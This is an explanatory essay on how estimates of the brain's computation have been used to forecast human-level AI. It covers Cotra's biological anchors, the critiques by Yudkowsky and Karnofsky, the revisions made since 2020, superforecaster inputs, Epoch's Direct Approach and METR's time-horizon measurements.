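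The cable is far too thick for a chip or a skull, so although it refutes the claimed physical limit, it doesn't show whether anyone can build a compact machine that does much better than a brain. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* supports a narrower case for the brain's efficiency. It reports that axons, the long output fibres of neurons, may already be at or near their physical limit. That would restrict what evolution could do with living cells, but it doesn't apply to chips, which have no axons.

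The dispute matters less for when human-level AI first arrives than for how much cheaper and better it can become later. The first such system could waste a lot of energy and still do the work, as aircraft did.

### Parameters and synapses

These comparisons usually match a model's weights, or parameters, to the brain's synapses. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about one for every 570 synapses if the brain has 10¹⁴. If each parameter were equivalent to one synapse, a model would have to be hundreds of times larger than GPT-3 to match a person.

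Cannell reached a similar figure by extrapolating from the results of GPT-3 and related models. He expected that models would need slightly more than 10¹⁴ parameters to score about as well as humans on benchmarks. This was much too high for many benchmarks. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 90.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The test's designers had estimated expert performance at 89.8%. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion for each token.

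Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation packs more knowledge into each connection would explain this. Another explanation would be that MMLU tests very little of what a brain does, since synapses also control the hands, process vision and store memories of last week. Either way, the number of connections is a poor guide to ability, because a small network trained for longer can match a larger one trained for less time.

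In 2022 Cannell proposed using the total computation in training as a measure of ability instead. For a model, this is the computation its developers spend. For an animal, it is the brain's computation per second multiplied by the time it takes to grow up. He gave a person about 10¹⁶ operations a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, which makes 10²⁵. His ranking included:

- honeybee: 10¹⁷
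- AlexNet, the image network of 2012: 5 × 10¹⁷
- cat: 2 × 10²¹
- raven: 2 × 10²²
- a system that learned to play Minecraft: 5 × 10²²
- GPT-3: 3 × 10²³
- human: 10²⁵

The order looks plausible, but people could disagree about whether an AI that plays Minecraft is cleverer than a cat. The human figure also depends on how Cannell converted brain operations to chip operations. He estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁴ operations a second, then multiplied by 100 because he thought its sparse signals let each operation achieve as much as 100 on a chip. Without that step, the human total is 10²³, which is lower than GPT-3's.

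Cannell treated training computation as an upper limit on ability, which a system may fall short of. His table includes the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which did about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. GPT-4 is a more relevant example. Outsiders estimate that it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, slightly more than Cannell's figure for a human, yet in 2023 it was far from doing nearly all intellectual work.

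### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton argued in 2023 that digital models have an advantage brains cannot have, because the same weights behave the same way on any suitable chip. A company can therefore run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. A person's knowledge lies in connections that suit only that person's brain, so nobody can load them into another brain. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the person dies.

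Identical copies can also combine what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies start with the same weights w, and each reads a different batch of text. Copy i works out the direction gᵢ in which changing the weights would most increase its errors. The training program averages these results and moves every copy the opposite way:

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Here η sets the size of the step. All the copies are identical again afterwards, and each has learned from all 1,000 batches.

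People have to pass on knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each holds 16 trillion bits. Conveying them at ten bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour, would take about 50,000 years. This figure exaggerates the difference, because many of those bits are redundant and a sentence can draw on what the listener already knows, but a teacher still can't pass on her own skill to a class in an afternoon.

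Hinton also recognised that chips use a lot of energy to make every copy of a model behave identically, while a brain can use cheap, irregular parts because it never has to match another brain.

This difference could bring human-level AI nearer, because pooling the copies' experience can make up for slow learning. Ten thousand copies that each work for a month together gather more than 800 years of experience. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person does, 1,000 copies doing similar jobs could get it quickly. Pooling helps less with knowledge specific to one workplace, such as why a particular client always rejects the first draft. It also can't happen until the company next trains the model.

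### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

Brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, is a different goal from building a machine that can do what a brain does. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute, the University of Electro-Communications and other institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

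Carlsmith puts Fugaku's speed at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so each simulated second took at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 10¹² per neuron. At that rate, simulating all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would take around 10²³ FLOP/s, a hundred million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

The two figures measure different things. The simulation reproduced the electrical behaviour of cells in detail so that neuroscientists can study how a seizure spreads, for example. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method. Yet the simulated cortex could not find food or learn a maze, because it had no body and its synapses did not change with experience. EfficientNet-B2 recognises objects in photographs with a tiny fraction of the computation, without reproducing any cells.

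Emulation also needs knowledge that faster computers do not provide. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. That was more memory than Izhikevich had available, so his program rebuilt the brain's anatomy at every time step.

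People therefore need to forecast progress in scanning and cell biology only if they expect human-level AI to come through emulation. If they expect it from trained networks, the slow progress with the worm isn't evidence of delay.

### What enough hardware implies

Hardware with as much computing power as the brain removes an obstacle to human-level AI, but it doesn't provide the algorithms. Carlsmith says his estimate does not imply that AI as capable as the brain will come soon, because creating the software might be extremely hard.

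Developers now create that software by training it, which takes far more computation than running the result. One image network in Carlsmith's report uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A chip that could run a human-level model might therefore be far too slow to train one. To get from an estimate of the brain's computation to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to estimate the computation needed for training.

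In 1990, a forecaster would have learned something from hearing that brain-scale computers would be affordable within 30 years, because a shortage of hardware could have delayed human-level AI for much longer. Today the existence of such computers gives almost no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because they would exist whether it is five years away or fifty. Even if Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain is a million times too low, a million H100s would supply enough, and the largest AI companies now own roughly that many chips.

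### First arrival and wide use

Energy and memory are unlikely to prevent the first human-level system from running. A machine of 1,250 H100s draws less than a megawatt, and companies already build data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts. Shortages of either could still delay the first system by limiting the number of large training runs and experiments.

Wide use depends much more on these limits. In 2022 Cannell imagined 60 million AI workers, each needing the equivalent of one high-end chip. Including servers, the chips would draw about 60 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of average electricity generation in the United States. If each worker instead needed 1,250 chips of its own, the total would be more than 50,000 gigawatts, over twice humanity's total rate of energy use.

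Whether AI workers can share chips depends partly on how they learn. Sharing works because all the copies use the same weights. If each worker learned on the job by changing its own weights, as a person's brain does, their weights would diverge and each worker would need its own memory to store them. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a brain-sized worker would cost about $2.50 an hour when 1,000 copies share the machine, but $2,500 an hour when it runs alone.

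Developers could avoid most of this cost by storing what each worker learns in notes or in a small set of added weights. If such methods are too limited, AI that learns as people do could exist for years before it is cheap enough to replace many of them. That would delay high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define partly by cost, but not human-level AI defined by ability alone.

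## How well have forecasts based on the brain done?

Long before anyone could train a large neural network, forecasters used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when computers would match it. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to do the retina's job, and about 10,000 times as many, or 10¹³, to match the whole brain. Extending the trend in computer speeds, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

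The predicted hardware was available on time, in 2008 according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not come with it. In 2010, two years before AlexNet, computers still could not reliably name the objects in a photograph.

People still disagree about what Moravec predicted. Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, attributes to him a forecast of human-level AI around 2010, which failed. Other readers point to a passage in the same book about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The AI researcher Paul Christiano read Moravec as predicting human-level AI some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins, which would make the forecast bold but not yet wrong.

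The figure of 10¹³ includes the computation needed to run a finished mind but omits the computation needed to produce one. This omission was natural in 1988, because programmers wrote a chess program and then ran it. Long and costly training runs became normal only with deep learning, more than twenty years later.

Other forecasts used different biological quantities. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 someone added up the computation in all the brains that evolution had produced on the way to humans, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off.

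### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, combined several of these quantities in a 2020 draft report. She was forecasting transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which probably, though not necessarily, requires a system about as capable as a person. She mainly asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

Three of Cotra's six answers start from a network the size of a brain. She took Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, guessed that an engineered model would need about ten times as much, and got 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Such a model would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Larger networks need more training examples, and the trend among existing models suggested about 10¹³ for one this large.

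The cost of each example depends on what Cotra called the horizon, the time a model must act before it can find out how well it did. Someone guessing the next word in a sentence finds out at once, while someone who founds a company may wait ten years. The total is

training FLOP = FLOP per second × horizon in seconds × number of examples

With round figures, the three versions come to:

- short horizon, 30 seconds: 10¹⁶ × 30 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³⁰
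- medium horizon, 30,000 seconds or about 8 hours: 3 × 10³³
- long horizon, 30 million seconds or about a year: 3 × 10³⁶

The other three anchors treat some natural process as the training run. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds of growing up to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its biological counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP/s for each animal. The last figure is so low because she treated every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

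The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through short DNA recipes for brains rather than through all possible brains. Cotra treated the genome as a model with 7.5 × 10⁸ weights. The total computation required is still enormous, because testing each recipe means growing a brain from it and waiting to see how well the animal does.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
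| Lifetime | 10²⁴, raised to about 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | about 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Network, medium horizon | about 10³³ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | about 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These weights were Cotra's own judgement of how plausible each anchor was. They add up to 90%, and she left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the six applied.

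### How the anchors became dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. A training run of 10³³ would have cost $10¹⁶, more than 100 times the world's yearly output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- hardware: the price of computation halves every 2.5 years;
- algorithms: better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years;
- spending: the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025, and the sum then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of national output.

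The date for each anchor is the year when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Cotra treated each anchor as a wide range of values, weighted and combined the ranges, and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year, growing by n orders of magnitude (factors of ten) takes n / log₁₀ g years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the distance that Cotra's model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. He also reports that she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, has put the real figure at 10.7. The two rates give:

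- at 3.6: 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042
- at 10.7: 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years, or about 2032

Cotra's own median came later than 2042 largely because she expected growth in spending to slow. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year only until 2025 and spending then doubles every two years, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year after 2025, and an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes until about 2049.

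Changing the biological anchor by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by 1.8 years at Cotra's slower growth rate and by 1 year at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate shifts the date by ten years. At Cotra's rate, her anchor would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date that much.

The choice of anchor could still matter a lot. The anchors based on a single childhood and on all of evolution are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is 31 years at the slower rate. Cotra's median depended little on any one anchor because she averaged over all of them, and the extremes roughly cancelled. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

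### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky published his critique in December 2021 as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph, and he argues that even a careful extrapolation of it cannot give a date if the forecaster knows nothing about the other two.

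Yudkowsky thinks the brain can't supply the third quantity, because it shows only how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction sounds absurd because people know how differently bodies and chips use energy. He argues that comparing numbers of operations would sound just as absurd if people knew as much about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

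Yudkowsky thought that correcting the choice of biological quantity would not help. Moravec counted the operations of one brain, someone in 2006 counted those of evolution, and Cotra counted those of training a brain-sized network. Each had an explanation of what the last forecaster got wrong, but Yudkowsky thought they all wrongly assumed that equal resources imply a similar method. In his view, offering several calculations with wide margins only made the result look more trustworthy than it was.

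He also objected to the assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a task needs. If methods improve by a factor of two every two or three years, he calculated, the techniques of 2006 should have been enough to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion in 2016. But researchers in 2006 could not usefully train networks with many layers, so more computation would not have been enough. A leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models because its makers had no good way to put the same effort into one larger model.

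Yudkowsky expected further changes of this kind before 2050. He argued that researchers look for the cheapest route to a result, so they would probably not build AGI by the expensive one whose cost Cotra had estimated. He also invoked Platt's law, a jibe named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits that pattern, with a median of about 2050.

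Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents object that if the biological estimate carries no information, it gives no reason to think that 2050 is too late. He concedes the point and restates his view as two separate claims: the estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he expects AGI sooner for other reasons. He declined to give a median year.

One of his guesses turned out badly. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra imagined and trained with the techniques of the time, would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but they also had new kinds of training, especially reinforcement learning on reasoning, so nobody has tested exactly what he guessed about the unchanged design.

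### Karnofsky's reply and Shulman's defence of Moravec

Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy the same month that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra argued that by the time anyone could afford to build AI by training a brain-sized network, somebody would probably have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. She did not claim that anyone would actually do it that way. On this argument, her dates should be somewhat late, if anything. She treated them as central estimates only because other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, could delay AI.

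Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A calculation gives an upper bound only if the method it describes would work, and he doubted that this method would. Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably would, given decades to refine it. Their main disagreement was about deep learning and had little to do with the brain.

Karnofsky listed three conditions under which he would take seriously an anchor based on the brain's power use in watts. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for useful computation, its abilities would have to resemble an insect's when it used about as much power as an insect's brain, and there would have to be no better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting such conditions. His reply is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, though it rests on rough impressions of which animal a program resembles.

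Karnofsky also disputed Platt's law. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, fitted a line to past forecasts, which implied that a forecast made in 2020 should give a date more than thirty years ahead. After Barnett dropped all predictions beyond 2100, the fit to Platt's law improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky did not think the law would discredit forecasters even if it held. His own median was about 2060, and judged against that date, he thought a forecaster who said 2010 to 2020 in 1988 had done impressively well, since most people then did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future.

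Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended Moravec on different grounds. Since the early days of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He inferred that hardware had contributed more to progress, partly because researchers discover better methods once they have enough computing power to try them. Moravec had overestimated how fast computers would get cheaper, and AI was years behind his forecasts, but the AI boom came at roughly the amount of computation he had predicted. Shulman also thought the critique was unfair because Moravec had expected human-level AI to require brain-scale hardware cheap enough for research, not just one machine of the right speed.

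Chess offers a way to compare the contributions of hardware and software. Christiano cited experiments that compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by a factor of far more than a thousand. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program can hardly reach it however much computing power it has.

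So both sides could cite chess as evidence. Better algorithms modestly reduce the computation needed for tasks that old methods can already do, and they make other tasks possible for the first time. In 2020, transformative AI was clearly in the second group. A reduction measured on an old task might therefore be too small an estimate for transformative AI, and this concern later proved important.

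### Byrnes on the lifetime anchor

In 2021 Byrnes took up the anchor to which Cotra had given the least weight. He assumed that the brain has its own undiscovered learning algorithm, and asked what would follow once someone found it. The relevant quantity would then be the computation a brain performs in one childhood, about 10²⁴ operations, which cost only about $10 million in 2019.

Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor for two main reasons. It clashed with how much data existing networks of that size would need, and it implied that somebody could already have trained such a system. Byrnes answered that a different algorithm would not need the same amount of data, and that nobody can run an algorithm before discovering it.

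Byrnes also objected to her factor of 1,000 for inefficiency. He argued that Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so a further penalty for human engineering was double counting. He thought the true factor might be well below one. He gave the example of a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A computer could simulate every cell and connection, or it could calculate the same rhythm from a single sine function.

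Byrnes saw a greater than 25% chance that, once researchers understood the algorithm, they would need less than ten years to build well-tested industrial systems and train them to transformative AI. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, and he thought a new method could reuse many of the same tools and chips. Training could also take less than 30 years. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft, used about 10²³ operations in 14 days, so ten times as many would take 140 days if the new algorithm could run in parallel to the same degree.

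GPT-4's training run, which used more than 10²⁴ operations, is not evidence against this view, because Byrnes's figure is for a particular algorithm that GPT-4 does not use. But his argument doesn't establish when that algorithm will be discovered.

### The revisions since 2020

In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for the years since 2020 and its projections for the next few. With Epoch's figures, the model gave 2030. All these dates come from Alexander's February 2026 review, in which he also asks where the original estimate went wrong.

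Alexander blames the error mostly on one number, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, a factor of 3.0 instead of 1.3. Correcting only this number in the simplified calculation raises total growth from a factor of 3.6 a year to 8.3, so twelve orders of magnitude take 13 years instead of 22. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had ignored the growing length of training runs. Correcting everything else shortens the time by little more than one further year.

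Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on the number and spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet at recognising images. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means methods improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly measure their progress towards a system that did not yet exist.

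This adjustment accounts for just under a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest was already apparent from the evidence. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. The chess comparison had suggested the same problem.

Several people noticed the weakness before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model depended on chips continuing to improve, and mentioned in passing that the figure for algorithms had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for key rates, which made the model too confident. According to Alexander, the model gave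 less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median.

Cotra had supplied a spreadsheet so that readers could try other values. When Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit and several growth rates at once in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so the result was little guide to how far the median would move if several errors all shifted it in the same direction, as they did in reality.

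### Whether the method itself failed

Alexander thinks the history supports careful forecasting, because correcting one or two numbers in a model from 2020 gives a date that looks reasonable in 2026. Someone replying on the forum LessWrong disagreed and sided with Yudkowsky, mainly arguing that estimating a quantity by multiplying guesses fails if one guess concerns something nobody understands, because that guess could be wrong by any amount. The method works for estimating the number of car dealerships, because moderate errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6.

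According to the reply, the nematode figure is a sign of a problem with the method. The number of operations performed by all the worms that ever lived seems to have no bearing on how hard it is to build AI, so a method that includes this number should make us doubt its other estimates too. On this view, averaging the estimates does not help, because two absurd estimates may cancel out to give a sensible-looking average that still rests on the same reasoning.

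The evolution anchor can be partly defended as an upper bound, which is Karnofsky's idea. Counting the operations performed by worms doesn't show how engineers will work, but it may indicate how much blind search would be more than enough. The figure is a reasonable ceiling, though hardly a useful one. Giving it a 10% weight in an estimate of what transformative AI will actually need is much harder to justify.

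The two sides also disagree about whether a change of paradigm has occurred. The LessWrong reply pointed to reasoning models, which improve by using more computation on each answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while earlier steps between GPT models had taken about a hundredfold increase. So progress had partly shifted to computation per answer, which Cotra's model did not track. Alexander accepts that this changed the trend but thinks the effect is too small to explain an error of orders of magnitude. A commenter added that extra computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training.

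On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late but mostly wrong about why. He expected a new method to overtake deep learning, but deep learning itself improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Alexander credits him with a broader argument, which doesn't depend on biology, that either the current method would succeed early or people would find another before 2050.

Even the verdict that 2052 is too late is provisional. Alexander compares that date with current opinion, which he describes as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and opinion could be wrong again. People have measured the growth in effective compute, but not how much of it transformative AI needs, because nobody has built such an AI, or at least shown that one exists by Karnofsky's definition.

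### What the brain contributed to these forecasts

The two famous errors came mainly from assumptions about AI development rather than about the brain. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate, but using Carlsmith's would delay Moravec's date by only several years. If Moravec did expect human-level AI around 2010, his mistake was to assume that powerful enough hardware was nearly all it required. Cotra included the computation needed for training but misjudged how fast algorithms improve. Moravec's forecast was too early and Cotra's was probably too late, so their errors don't provide a simple rule for correcting the next forecast.

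The record also provides no evidence about most of the resemblances between brains and AI. Cotra assumed that the amount of computation in a brain, a childhood or evolution was a rough guide to the amount that engineers would need. She did not assume that networks represent words as the cortex does, have a global workspace or learn by the same rule as the brain, so her calculation could have stayed the same even if someone had proved in 2020 that the inside of a transformer was nothing like a brain.

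This is why Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is a serious objection to her, and why her date, right or wrong, would not settle whether similarity of process matters. Byrnes is the exception because his low figure applies only if AI learns the way the brain does. Evidence about how brains and models learn is therefore directly relevant to it.

In 2020, estimates based on the brain suggested an endpoint for extrapolation that test scores could not easily provide, because nobody knew what score on any test would amount to transformative AI. The endpoint was a wide range, but it gave people who thought such AI was centuries away a reason to reconsider. It was much less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2050, because that depended on growth rates.

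The anchors still allow a crude test. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, it passed the raised lifetime anchor of 10²⁷ in 2023 and reached the short-horizon anchor of 10³⁰ around 2026. At the same rate, it will reach 10³³ around 2029 and 10³⁶ around 2032.

Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs in training. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed, since models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. He is confusing Cotra's horizon with the length of the tasks a model can complete after training. Language models learn mostly from predicting one token at a time, and by early 2026 they could complete many tasks that take people hours. That suggests training on short examples can teach models to do longer tasks, which favours the anchors that require less compute. If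 effective compute passes 10³⁶ and transformative AI still has not arrived, the brain-sized network will have failed as a guide, much as Moravec's supercomputer did.

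## How do forecasters weigh the brain against benchmark trends?

Cotra's model combined a brain-based estimate of the computation that transformative AI needs with assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms. Replacing those assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament shows how far her date moves when the brain-based estimate stays the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

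| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

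The model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that somebody could afford the necessary computation by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the central result as about 2080, but 2090 fits better with the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100.

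Spending made the biggest difference between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters'. Over 25 years, Cotra's rates for prices and spending would make the largest affordable training run about a million times bigger, while the superforecasters' rates would make it about 540 times bigger. By 2023, two of the superforecasters' predictions had already proved wrong. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI put the cost of 2023's largest run at $60 million. They also expected computation to cost more in 2024 than it did in 2023, and some had relied on outdated prices. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters had answered each key question.

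The tournament's result of 2090 is therefore weak evidence against Cotra's date. It is not evidence about the brain comparison, because no one in the tournament had to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. That estimate can matter more than all the others. One critic lowered Cotra's training requirements, kept her other inputs, and got a median of about 2030.

### The reasons the teams gave

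The participants worked in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments. Those who expected AI early cited rapid recent progress, the possibility that making models larger would keep improving them without new ideas, and arms races between countries. Those who expected it later cited a shortage of training data, the poor record of predictions about AI, and the difficulty of solving the last few per cent of a problem.

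Only one of the arguments Hadshar quotes appeals directly to the human mind, and it supports a later date. Some members of one team thought AI would require "a greater understanding of human mental processes" and better maps of them. None of the quoted arguments uses a likeness between brains and networks as a reason to expect AI sooner. One team suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra and Kurzweil, who had studied the question for a long time and based their forecasts on the brain. Anyone who did so relied indirectly on a comparison with the brain without weighing it themselves.

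The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI later than the model's date of 2090. In a survey after the tournament, they gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gave 35% using their inputs. AI counted as transformative only if world output rose more than 15% above its previous record within a year. In the tournament, however, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To count as advanced, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game.

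### Scaling laws in place of biology

In May 2023 Epoch published the Direct Approach, a model much like Cotra's that estimates the required computation from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a language model's average error falls with more training.

Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because human text is partly unpredictable. Let d be the model's average penalty per token above that minimum. An ideal judge who reads a human text and asks whether a person or the model wrote it gains, on average, d units of evidence from each token. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

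ln 10 / d tokens

This is about 230 tokens if d is 0.01 and about 2,300 if d is 0.001. Epoch reasoned that if a model's writing were indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, the model could do the scientist's work. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to make d small enough. The standard is still human, but it is based on what people write rather than how their brains work. The requirement may be too high, because a model might do good science before it could imitate every habit of a scientist's prose.

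Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into this model too.

| Source of the growth rates | Cotra's model | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own defaults | about 2050 | 2036 |
| Superforecasters | about 2090 | 2065 |

Changing the assumed growth rates moves the forecast date by 40 years in Cotra's model and 29 in Epoch's. Replacing the biology-based estimates with scaling laws moves it by 14 or 25 years, depending on the growth rates used, and some of that shift comes from Epoch's more recent data on other inputs. Forecasters who disagree about the date may therefore gain little from arguing about the brain until they agree on how fast spending will grow and algorithms will improve. Epoch's defaults had spending growing by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%.

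### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasts of computation also require an assumption about how much computation produces human-level ability. Time horizons avoid this assumption by measuring ability directly. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which the nonprofit METR now maintains.

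METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

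P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

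The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 a year, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or a factor of about 17 a year. METR lowered some recent values in March after correcting an error, and later estimates of the doubling time were about four months, or a factor of eight a year.

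*METR Time Horizons* said the faster growth suggested that AGI might be about three years away. But it predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

### Why long readings are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The estimate then depends on extending a curve beyond the data, and a few tasks can change it a lot.

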